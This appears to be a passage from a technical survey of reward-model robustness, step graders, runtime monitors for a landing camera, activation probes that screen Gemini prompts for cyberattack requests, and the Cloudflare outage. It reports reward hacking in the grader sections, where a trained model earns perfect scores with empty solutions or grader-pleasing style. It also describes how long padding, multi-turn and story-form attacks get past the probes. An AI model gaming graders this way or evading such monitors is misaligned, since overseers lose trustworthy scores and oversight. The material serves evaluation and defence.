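Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on transformed inputs measures quality better, since a model can do well on the originals by exploiting quirks such as the boxed answers. The remedy raised accuracy on transformed inputs by 3.2 to 4.3 points on three subsets and lowered it by 2.2 on safety. They suggest that safety did not benefit because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning subset improved even though the data contained no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either.

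The effect on paraphrases themselves was uneven. On Chat Hard, the loss under paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the loss under all other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. One possible reason is that training paraphrased only the answers, while the test also paraphrased the prompts. The method may also make scores less sensitive to wording in general, which would explain why it helped with transformations that look nothing like paraphrases.

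The researchers then had each reward model pick one of 64 answers that a language model had written to each prompt. In another setting, they trained the language model on the picked answers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, acting as the judge, preferred the results of the paraphrase-trained reward model in every setting, in up to 59% of comparisons. The same model had written the training paraphrases, so any stylistic preferences it has could have entered the reward model through them and then influenced the verdicts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human judges might give a different picture.

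### Changes in confidence that leave the ranking intact

A test of rankings does not detect changes in scores that leave the better answer ahead. Suppose a reward model's confidence in the better answer, σ(*r*_w − *r*_l), falls from 0.95 to 0.55 when a user makes a few typing errors. The ranking is unchanged, but the gap between the scores shrinks from 2.94 to 0.20. If a training algorithm updates the language model in proportion to this gap, the update towards the better answer is about a fifteenth as large.

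Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, developed a statistical test for such changes. They record the confidence *M*ᵢ for each original pair and *M*′ᵢ for the altered version, then divide the mean of the differences Δᵢ = *M*ᵢ − *M*′ᵢ by their standard deviation to get an effect size. If the alteration had no effect, the original and altered confidences would be interchangeable, and each Δᵢ would be as likely to be negative as positive. To check whether chance could have produced the effect, the test therefore flips the signs at random *B* times and counts the number *c* of cases in which the resulting statistic is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (*c* + 1)/(*B* + 1), the same form as the conformal p-value.

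This procedure doesn't require the differences to follow a normal distribution, and Zang and colleagues found that they often don't. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm for about 40% of perfectly stable models, so the method includes a correction that limits the expected share of findings that are false.

An audit of 26 reward models tested five alterations to prompts and five to answers. On chat data, translating the answers significantly lowered confidence in 22 of the models, replacing words with synonyms did so in 20, and adding spaces around punctuation in the prompt did so in only three. Changes to answers were generally more damaging than changes to prompts, which matters for training because the language model controls the answers.

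Not all of the alterations are neutral. Expanding the worse answer can add useful detail, in which case lower confidence would be correct. The effect size also does not measure how much confidence a model lost in absolute terms. If confidence falls by 0.01 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.01, the effect size is 1, larger than any in the chat audit, although a loss that small would hardly matter.

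Zang and colleagues found reward models much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. This appears to conflict with the results of Wu and colleagues, whose standard model lost the most accuracy on reasoning. The results probably differ because reWordBench includes changes aimed at specific quirks in mathematics and code, such as the swapped answer formats, while Zang and colleagues used the same ten general alterations in every domain. A model can be stable under those general alterations and still depend on a quirk they don't test.

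To test whether the audit predicts how reward models affect the language models trained with them, the researchers chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high. They used each one to train two language models, one on clean data and one on data containing the alterations, and GPT-4o judged which gave better answers. The model trained on altered data won less often when the measured risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The correlation between the change in ranking accuracy and the win rate was only −0.261, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of ten.

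The comparison favours the audit, though, because the models were chosen from the two extremes of the audit's own measure. This tends to produce a strong correlation with that measure, and the models may have differed much less in their change in accuracy. A fairer test would draw reward models at random. The win rate also compares two language models trained with the same reward model, so a poor reward model could look good if both language models turned out equally poor.

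How a reward model computes its score may affect how much it depends on wording. Explicit reward models add a scoring layer to a language model, while implicit ones derive the score from the probabilities a language model gives to the words of an answer. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* presents theory and experiments indicating that implicit models rely more on individual words and perform worse when the wording shifts. Of the two implicit models among the 26 that Zang and colleagues audited, one had the largest effect sizes of all for longer and more structured answers, while the other had no significant weakness on chat data.

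### Graders that score each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the solution as a whole. Developers use these models to train language models on mathematics and to guide them as they write. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when such a grader receives text from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. At each step, a language model wrote five possible continuations, and an open grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, picked the one to keep.

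This guidance raised the accuracy of four standard mathematics models on all three test sets. For three reasoning models, accuracy fell in eight of nine cases, by 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Chance could explain many of these falls individually, but the reasoning models clearly did not gain from the guidance as the standard models did.

In the ninth case, however, guidance raised the accuracy of a reasoning model based on Llama from 24% to 41.5% on one set of olympiad problems. That is more than the 32% of problems the model solved at least once in four unguided attempts. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that guidance consistently fails to help reasoning models, and they do not explain this exception.

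They then fitted linear probes, which are simple regressions, to predict the grader's final score from its internal activations in a single layer. For text from standard models, the probes predicted almost nothing in the early layers and improved only in the later ones. For text from reasoning models, the probes explained over 60% of the variation in scores from the second layer onwards. Early layers have done little processing, so this suggests that the scores depend heavily on surface features of the text.

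The researchers trained sparse autoencoders to identify those features. An encoder turns a layer's activations *x* into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them 0, and a decoder uses the list to approximate *x* as *x*′. Training makes the error ‖*x* − *x*′‖² small while keeping the number of active entries low. After training, each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to a recognisable pattern, which researchers identify by reading the passages that activate the feature. In this study, each list had 32,768 features, about 60 of them active at a time.

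Dontsov and colleagues looked for features in a middle layer that respond more to text from reasoning models than to text from standard ones. They gave each feature a preference score of *a*_R/(*a*_R + *a*_S), where *a*_R is its average activation on text from a reasoning model and *a*_S is its average activation on text from a standard model. They selected 50 features that scored above 0.7 consistently across many comparisons. Ten responded to mathematical content, and the other 40 responded to formatting such as spacing, special characters and punctuation.

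The 80% figure describes only 50 features, about 0.15% of the total, and does not measure how much formatting affects the score. The researchers chose these features because they respond to text from reasoning models, which has distinctive formatting, and not for their influence on the score. A feature can detect a row of line breaks without affecting the grader's verdict. Switching these features off and measuring the change in score would test their influence directly, much as Chen and colleagues tested attention heads in safety guards by strengthening them. Without such a test, the features are a plausible but unproven explanation of the grader's failure.

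### What a step grader checks

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) made some changes to mathematical solutions that should leave a process reward model's score unchanged and others that should lower it. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the Qwen grader and for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, which estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer.

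| Change | Qwen grader | Skywork grader |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed, solution kept | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording the question had almost no effect, but removing it, which should have mattered a great deal, also hardly changed the Qwen grader's average score. A bug that emptied the question field would be hard to notice from the scores. Replacing the question with an unrelated one also lowered the score much less than changing its numbers did. The grader seems to check a solution's steps against whatever is comparable in the question, but often fails to detect that the solution answers a different question.

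Results vary widely around the averages. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the Skywork grader reliably penalises unrelated questions, with scores typically falling by about 0.8, while the Qwen grader largely misses them. Yet in their own averages, the Qwen grader penalises these questions more than Skywork does. Starting scores may explain some of this, since a solution that already scores 0.1 can't lose 0.8. The added assumptions also vary in seriousness. In the published example, the solution assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues as before, which may not make the remaining steps wrong.

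The Qwen grader sharply penalised most solutions with mismatched numbers, so Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current process reward models detect fluent text instead of verifying reasoning is too strong for that grader. But the training data gives reason to expect such graders to be lenient. Agrawal (2026) points out in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that even a failed solution often contains many correct steps before its first serious mistake. Most steps in the training data are therefore labelled "correct", and a grader that learns to approve anything plausible will usually match the label.

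### Optimising against the score

Optimising answers against a reward model finds inputs that researchers didn't think of when they tested it by changing existing answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known measurements of how this optimisation affects answer quality. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and measured how the large model scored the results.

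Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised answers and the original ones. The gain in true quality approximately followed

*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Both curves rise at first and then fall, even as the smaller reward model's score keeps rising. Setting the slope to 0 gives the peak, which is at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and *d* = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

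For instance, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-*n* works best at *d* = 2, a divergence of 4 nats. By the usual bound on best-of-*n*, this corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Quality would fall back to its original level only at *d* = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. Reinforcement learning can reach that divergence, though best-of-*n* rarely does.

A developer can't find the peak from the reward model's score, because the decline doesn't show up in that score. Finding it requires an independent measure of quality, such as fresh human judgements. According to Tiwari and colleagues, Gao and colleagues showed that larger reward models delay the decline but don't prevent it. One limitation of the original experiments is that they would have counted any error the large reward model shared with the small ones as quality.

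Mathematics is a more reliable test because the problems have known answers. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, using only the scores of a process reward model. When a small Skywork model did the scoring, the average score it gave rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4%.

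They then reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems, keeping the mathematics the same. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. Before training, the language model had averaged 0.246, so 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43%, came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy stayed so low that this part probably doesn't reflect better mathematics either.

This result shows why a grader can pass a rewording test and still fail in training. Rewording ordinary solutions had changed the larger Skywork grader's scores by only 0.02 on average. Rewording the trained model's solutions lowered the smaller grader's scores by 0.169, about eight times as much. The graders' different sizes may explain part of the gap, but training also selects for whatever wording the grader overrates. Ordinary solutions rarely contain much of that wording, so rewording them removes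 little of it.

The experiment shows that the grader's score can rise almost to its maximum without any improvement in accuracy. The low accuracy itself is weak evidence about training in general. The language model had 1.5 billion parameters and solved almost none of the problems to begin with, so it produced very few correct solutions for any grader to reward. A capable model on easier problems might improve for a while before it began to exploit the grader, as in the curves of Gao and colleagues.

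### Credit for empty answers

The same language model failed in a simpler way with the Qwen grader. Within 100 training steps, the average score reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0. Every response had become the same short sentence introducing a solution, with no solution after it.

This worked because the grader checks each step for errors and gives the whole solution the score of its worst step. Any step in a full solution can therefore lower its score, but a sentence with no mathematics has no mathematical mistakes to penalize. The Skywork grader, which estimates the chance of success, instead rewarded elaborate but flawed solutions.

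Training cannot easily recover from such a collapse. When all the answers in a group are identical, they get the same score, and subtracting the average leaves 0 for each. The scores then provide no training signal, even though every answer is useless.

Graders that are given the correct answer can make a similar mistake. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced a collapsed training run to a language model that was supposed to compare each response with a reference answer but was giving credit to responses that contained no answer. To repair the grader, they cut ordinary solutions off near the beginning, labeled the fragments as wrong, and added them to its training data.

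This repair addresses a known failure, and another may appear in a later training run. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with a check of the final answer, which would have given the empty responses no credit. They also recommend testing a grader in a trial training run before relying on it. A first test that takes less compute is to have the grader score a few responses with no content for each prompt. If these score higher than the language model's typical attempts, the model will probably learn to produce them during training.

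### Correct answers in the wrong format

For problems with a definite answer, developers often use a rule-based checker instead of a learned grader. The checker extracts the final answer from the response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a reference. An empty response fails because there is nothing to extract. The checker can also reject a correct answer if its rules don't cover the format. If the reference is 1/2, a strict checker may reject 0.5, 50% and "one half". A checker that only reads boxed answers will miss a correct answer given in the last sentence instead.

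Such errors can teach a language model to write in the expected format. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly four times, writing 0.5 three times and 1/2 once, and the checker accepts only 1/2. Training then makes fractions more likely, which does little harm in itself. If the checker rejects all four answers, every score is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to training, just as if it were too hard for the model.

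The damage is greater when an answer's format depends on the method used to reach it. Suppose one method of solving a class of problems is right 60% of the time but tends to produce decimals, and the checker accepts only 60% of its correct answers. Another method is right 45% of the time but produces simple fractions, and the checker accepts 95% of its correct answers. The first method earns a reward in 36% of attempts and the second in about 43%, so training favours the less accurate method.

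Looser rules reject fewer correct answers but can accept wrong ones. A checker that ignores units, for example, accepts 5 centimetres when the answer is 5 metres. Developers can also pass rejected answers to a language model to be checked again, but that brings back the risk of giving credit for empty answers.

The most direct way to measure the problem is to have people reread a sample of the rejected answers. Suppose a checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and reviewers find that 60 of the 400 rejected answers were also correct. In that case, 15% of the answers the checker rejected were correct, but it rejected only 9% of all the correct answers. A paper could report either figure as the checker's "error rate", so error rates are comparable between checkers only if they have the same denominator.

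## Experiments on runtime monitors

Unlike a checker for mathematics problems, a runtime monitor has no reference answer, because nobody knows the right output when the system acts. It has to estimate from other evidence whether to trust the system. Work on this problem is most advanced in machine perception, where a vehicle's camera keeps capturing scenes that are not in its developers' data.

### Three monitors for a landing camera

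*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for a vision model that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The paper calls an input a data threat if it could make the model fail, and distinguishes three kinds. A domain violation lies outside the operating domain, the conditions under which engineers designed the system to work. An out-of-distribution threat lies inside that domain but differs from the training data. An in-distribution error resembles the training data, but the model gets it wrong.

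Each kind of threat has its own monitor. A domain monitor applies written rules to measurements such as the aircraft's position, which can come from sensors other than the camera. A distribution monitor compares the image with the training images, without using the model. A model-scope monitor checks the model's internal values or its output for signs of error. Under this scheme, the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores are model-scope monitors, although most researchers call them out-of-distribution detectors. A strange score can result either from an unusual input or from the model misreading an ordinary one.

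The operating domain in the study requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a "landing cone". The cone limits six quantities; for example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and at most 4 degrees to either side. In the public dataset, 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images met the cone's limits, and the researchers discarded the rest. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

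The domain monitor checks only the cone, because the dataset has no weather records. The distribution monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and quantity of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training set. The model-scope monitor stores the ranges of the detector's final-layer values for groups of correct detections, and rejects an image when a new detection falls outside every group's ranges.

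An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or draws a box in the wrong place. A box is right only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the area the two cover together. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all test images. The last column, calculated from those three, is the share of the images rejected by a monitor on which the detector was wrong.

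| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together rejected about half of the errors. The monitors overlap noticeably, since their separate gains add up to 12.7 points but their combined gain is 9.7, which the researchers describe as nearly the sum.

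The last column is less encouraging. Images rejected at random would have an error rate of about 20%. The domain and distribution monitors did only slightly better, and chance could explain the difference. All three monitors together rejected 41% of the images but lowered the error rate among the rest only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The model-scope monitor alone lowered it to 18.1% while rejecting 11%.

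This comparison is somewhat unfair to the domain monitor, which is meant to keep the system within the conditions its developers have evidence for. The system may give a good result for an aircraft 5 degrees to the side, but nobody has shown that it does so reliably.

### Why monitors and models disagree

A distribution monitor can reject unusual images that the detector handles well, because models often generalise beyond their training data. The monitors can also miss difficult images. If an image contains a road that looks like a runway but has ordinary brightness and a normal approach angle, nothing about it would trigger either the domain monitor or the distribution monitor.

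A second experiment shows both kinds of disagreement. The researchers altered the test images with noise, fog, brightness changes and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. Under the mildest noise, the distribution monitor rejected 99.8% of the images, even though the detector was right on 68% of them. Under medium "frosted" blur, the detector's error rate nearly doubled to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as before the blur. The blur probably left the four measured properties close to normal.

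The fog images show that the domain monitor can check only part of the written operating domain. Fog violates that domain, but the monitor receives only position and attitude, so it accepts a foggy image whenever the aircraft is inside the cone. The distribution monitor caught most of the heavy fog by its effect on the image.

The model-scope monitor did poorly on badly damaged images. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor caught only about one in 17 of those errors. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the numbers behind each detection, so it has nothing to examine when the detector finds no runway. A missed runway can therefore pass as a normal result. Dario and colleagues recommend running the distribution monitor first for this kind of damage, but they conclude that all three monitors reject too many good images for use in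 safety-critical systems.

### What aviation guidance requires

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. A developer's assurance work supports the system's intended function only within the defined operating domain and at a stated level of performance, so the guidance includes objectives for monitoring both. Another objective is to provide an indication of confidence in the model's output, based on measurements or an uncertainty estimate, but it sets no minimum accuracy for that indication.

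*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) summarises the certification guidance as mandatory supervision of environmental conditions during operation, plus a check that those conditions match the training distribution. These correspond to the domain and distribution monitors. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance also lists the model's "situation representation", its internal picture of the scene, as something to monitor. The paper proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features the model normally relies on are absent, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident.

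Regulators are still turning these requirements into rules. In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ED-324, an industry standard for certifying aeronautical products that use AI, as still under development.

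### Reading a language model's internal state

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers as its input. For each token, a layer of the model produces a list of numbers **x**, called an activation. The simplest probe multiplies each list by learned weights **w** and averages the results over the *n* tokens of a prompt:

score = (1/*n*) Σ_j **w** · **x**_j.

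The probe flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. It adds very little to the cost of the service because it uses activations that the model already computes to answer. Using a separate language model of similar size as the monitor could double that cost.

Such a probe usually assesses the request, whereas the landing monitors assess the reliability of the model's answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate security requests, such as a student's question about how a famous breach happened or a programmer's request for a review of vulnerable code.

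The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, which included only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation and no long prompts. The validation data they used to set the thresholds had no long prompts either. For the main test, they added whole code repositories to short requests, producing prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

### Long prompts and the design of the probe

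When a probe averages its scores over every token, the other tokens dilute a harmful passage, as the padding did in the texts that Chen and colleagues gave to text-based guards. Suppose a harmful passage has 200 tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. With 200 other tokens, the average is 2 and the probe flags the prompt. With 899,800 others, the average is almost −1 and the probe does not flag it.

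Attention probes weight tokens by learned importance, but padding dilutes these weights too, as it does inside text-based guards. A design called MultiMax avoids this dilution by taking the highest token score from each of several sets of learned weights, called heads, and adding those scores together.

Taking a maximum has the same drawback as chunked detection, because every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. A compromise is to compute a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest. This reduces the effect of a single odd token, but a harmful passage can still stand out.

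The table gives error rates for several designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the same prompts.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
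| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

Kramár and colleagues attribute the attention probe's trouble with long prompts to false alarms, but in their results the probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed almost nine in ten attacks. Training on long prompts fixed this at 22 times the training cost. The probe with ten-token windows came close to the same result after training only on short examples, and they selected it for further experiments.

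AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best, searched about 2,500 probe designs. The best design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. This result is weaker evidence that probes generalise from short prompts to long ones, because the search feedback included some long prompts.

How the probe designs rank depends on how the test inputs differ from the training data. On public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same distribution, the ordinary attention probe was among the best. A developer who tested only on such data could pick a probe that misses nearly all long attacks.

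A single summary score can hide the same failure. Kramár and colleagues take a weighted average of all the error rates, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. By that measure, the ordinary attention probe has a lower error (3.5%) than MultiMax (5.4%), even though MultiMax catches nearly every long attack. The weights suit a service with few attackers, but developers also need to check the separate error rates.

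### What the probes still missed

The selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually. More multi-turn training data might help, since the probes were trained on only 41 such examples. The selected probe also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The researchers say their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

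False alarms also remain a problem at scale, since the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. One remedy is a cascade, in which the probe decides clear cases and passes those with intermediate scores to a language model. The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either component alone, and cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. The main text reports that this cascade deferred 8% of queries to Flash, while an appendix reports about 3%. The error bars overlap widely, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

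A cascade of this kind can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. A long attack whose score has been diluted to −1 looks clearly harmless, so the probe accepts it and the language model never receives it. A language model is also not always reliable as the second check. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller version, missed 55% of the long attacks.

AlphaEvolve was used to search for attack prompts to test the probes. In early runs, it sometimes wrote prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring code counted a missing response as a successful attack by default. A language model in training can similarly learn to give empty answers when a grader rewards them. The researchers changed the code to count a missing response as a failed attack.

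The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues publish no error rates from live use. Their main experiments cover one kind of misuse and only the model's inputs, so they do not show how well a probe would detect a harmful reply while the model is still generating it.

### Changes to the monitored model

A probe can also fail when an update to the language model changes the model's activations, even on identical prompts. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested frozen probes in 2,520 combinations of model, monitoring task, update, layer and random seed. According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), the study found that a mapping between the old and new activations repaired all 111 degraded cases in one targeted set. Developers can fit the mapping by running the same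 unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model.

The criterion for a repair was lenient, requiring it to recover at least half of the lost AUROC or reach an AUROC above 0.70. AUROC also depends only on how the scores rank the prompts, so it stays the same if an update raises every score by the same amount, even though a probe with a fixed threshold then flags more prompts. Developers therefore need to recheck the threshold as well as the ranking. EASA's aviation guidance has a comparable rule. When a developer moves an approved model to a new installation or computing platform, a set of objectives that includes the confidence indication applies again.

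Activations can also become unfamiliar when the topic changes but the model stays the same. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes that describe a prompt by its similarity to a set of reference examples. When trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, these probes reached an AUROC of 75.3 out of 100, compared with 63.0 for standard probes. The two types performed about equally when trained to imitate a safety guard, at 77.9 and 78.3.

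### From landing cones to open text

The domain monitor is the hardest of the three to transfer. A landing system has a short list of physical limits, and instruments other than the camera can measure most of them. A general chat service has no agreed list of acceptable topics, and the message itself is often the only evidence available. A chat service's users also change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared training prompts with later real ones in 192 settings and found that models performed worse, particularly when the prompts came from different groups of users or different regions.

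Developers can still use ordinary code to enforce some of a gate's input requirements, such as length. A length check would have flagged every long prompt in the Gemini tests as outside the probe's training range, without assessing its content. The service could then have sent those prompts to a classifier tested at that length. A narrow service, such as one for train timetable questions, could also restrict topics, but would need another classifier to do so.

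Simple distribution checks also apply to text, with the same limitation as in the landing study. A monitor can check the length and mix of characters in text as it would check brightness and edges in an image. These checks can reveal garbled text or an unexpected alphabet, but they miss an attack phrased as a routine security question because its length and characters look normal.

Model-scope monitoring transfers most directly, because language models also have internal states that may indicate an error. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a frozen probe meant to detect when a language model confuses who has which obligation. On all six models tested, the probe detected errors better than the model's own confidence did under each of three changes: new vocabulary, new distracting text and more interfering information. With two changes combined, it still did better on five of the six. This is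 a narrow task with definite right answers, whereas people may disagree about whether a gate has misjudged a request. The probe also monitors the model that does the task, so to find out when a safety probe is wrong, developers would have to train another detector on that probe's mistakes.

Rejecting an input also has different consequences for a landing system and a chat service. A landing camera takes many images, so the system may be able to discard one and use the next, or hand control to the pilot, though later images won't help if fog persists. A chat user sends one message and expects an answer to it. A chat service that rejected 41% of its inputs, as the combined landing monitors did, would need a fallback that could handle that share of its traffic.

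Methods that monitor average performance avoid some of these difficulties, because they don't require a verdict on each input. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies one such method both to image classification and to a medical language model that gradually receives questions from another field. The basic idea is to have a second model estimate the loss on *N* unlabelled cases and to correct that estimate with *n* cases that people have checked:

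estimated risk = (1/*N*) Σ_i ℓ̂_i + (1/*n*) Σ_j (ℓ_j − ℓ̂_j),

where ℓ̂ is the second model's estimate of the loss on a case and ℓ is the true loss. If the second model finds errors in 5% of 10,000 answers, but people find that it underestimates the error rate by two points on a sample of 200, the corrected estimate is 7%. A team could use this to decide when to retrain a gate or stop relying on it, but the estimate says nothing about which of today's messages the gate has misjudged.

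## Failures reported from systems in use

Experiments test a gate on inputs that researchers anticipated. Faults in live systems often come from changes that nobody connected with the gate, and outsiders rarely learn the details unless a company publishes them. Companies have described two such faults at length. In one, a bot detector at Cloudflare received an oversized file. In the other, graders at Anthropic and OpenAI received reasoning text that the developers meant to withhold from them.

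### A list with too many features

Cloudflare relays and protects traffic for many websites. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from an automated program, or bot. Website owners can write rules that use the score, for example to block bots. The model depends on a configuration file that lists its features, which are the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. A database query produces a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network so that the model keeps up with new kinds of bot.

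According to Cloudflare's account, published on the day of the outage (Cloudflare, 2025), engineers changed a database system's permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025. The query that produced the file selected a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. This had worked because users could see the columns of only one database. After the change, they could also see those of an underlying database with a table of the same name, so the query returned duplicates.

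The detector's software reserved memory for at most 200 features. About 60 were in use, but the new file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which doesn't fully explain this, because the number of features must have more than tripled to pass 200.

Engineers were introducing the permissions change to one part of the database cluster at a time. A gradual rollout usually limits the damage from a mistake, but this one only made the failure intermittent. If the query ran on an updated part of the cluster, it produced a bad file that went to the whole network. Five minutes later the query might run on an older part and produce a good file to replace the bad one, so the network failed, recovered and failed again.

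The engineers suspected an attack because of this pattern and because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, happened to go down at about the same time. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and had distributed an older, working file by 14:30. All services were back to normal by 17:06.

Outside measurements confirm the symptoms. ThousandEyes, an internet monitoring company, reports in *Cloudflare outage analysis november 18 2025* (2025) that failures began at around 11:30 and were server errors, not lost connections. However, it relies on Cloudflare's own review for the cause.

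### One bad file, two different failures

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles each request, to a new one. Both versions received the bad file. Code in the new proxy detected that the file had too many features and returned an error. The code that called it could not handle errors, so the program crashed, and visitors got an error page for any request that depended on the bot detector.

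The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Low scores indicate bots, so websites with rules to block bots would have turned away many human visitors. Websites that didn't use the score in their rules were unaffected.

A website's rule could not distinguish this zero from a real score. The choice of scale was also arbitrary, and if high scores had indicated bots, the same zero would have let every bot through. A separate value for "no score" would have let each website choose its own fallback, such as giving visitors a simple puzzle.

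The new proxy's crash did more damage but was much easier to notice. According to Cloudflare's timeline, an automated test detected the problem three minutes after customers' traffic first showed errors. If every customer had been on the old proxy, the first sign might have been complaints from people mistaken for bots.

At 13:05, during the outage, the engineers switched two other services, a data store and a login system, to the old version of the proxy because the same fault did less harm there.

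### Treating internal files like user input

Several assumptions had to fail together to cause the outage. The engineers who wrote the query assumed that it would return columns from only one database. The detector's developers assumed that a file from Cloudflare's own systems would be well formed. The new proxy's developers assumed that the number of features would never reach the limit. In the old proxy, a missing score looked like a real one. All these assumptions had held in normal operation, so ordinary tests gave little reason to question them.

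Cloudflare has pledged to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it would check user input. It also promised more switches for turning features off across the whole network, a review of how each part of the proxy fails, and a way to stop error reports from overloading its machines. During the outage, its debugging systems used so much computing power that they slowed traffic.

The limit of 200 features was itself a check, and it worked, but the new proxy had no safe response when a file failed it. The proxy could have rejected the file and kept using the previous one. A feature list five minutes or even an hour old would probably have detected bots almost as well, so falling back on it would have done far less harm than failing closed.

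A size limit also misses many faulty files. If each of the 60 features had appeared twice, the file would have had 120 entries and passed. The model might then have received inputs unlike any in its training data and returned wrong scores without a crash. To catch this, the software would have to check for duplicate names and compare the list with the one used in training. MITRE's rule of accepting only inputs that conform to a specification suits a list of features, because engineers know what the list should contain.

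Cloudflare sends out each file quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, which leaves little time for testing. But even a one-minute trial on a few machines would have revealed the crash and fit within the five-minute cycle.

### Graders that received the chain of thought

People noticed the fault at Cloudflare within minutes because websites stopped working. But a fault in a grader's input can go unnoticed through the training of several models, because training continues normally and the scores look plausible.

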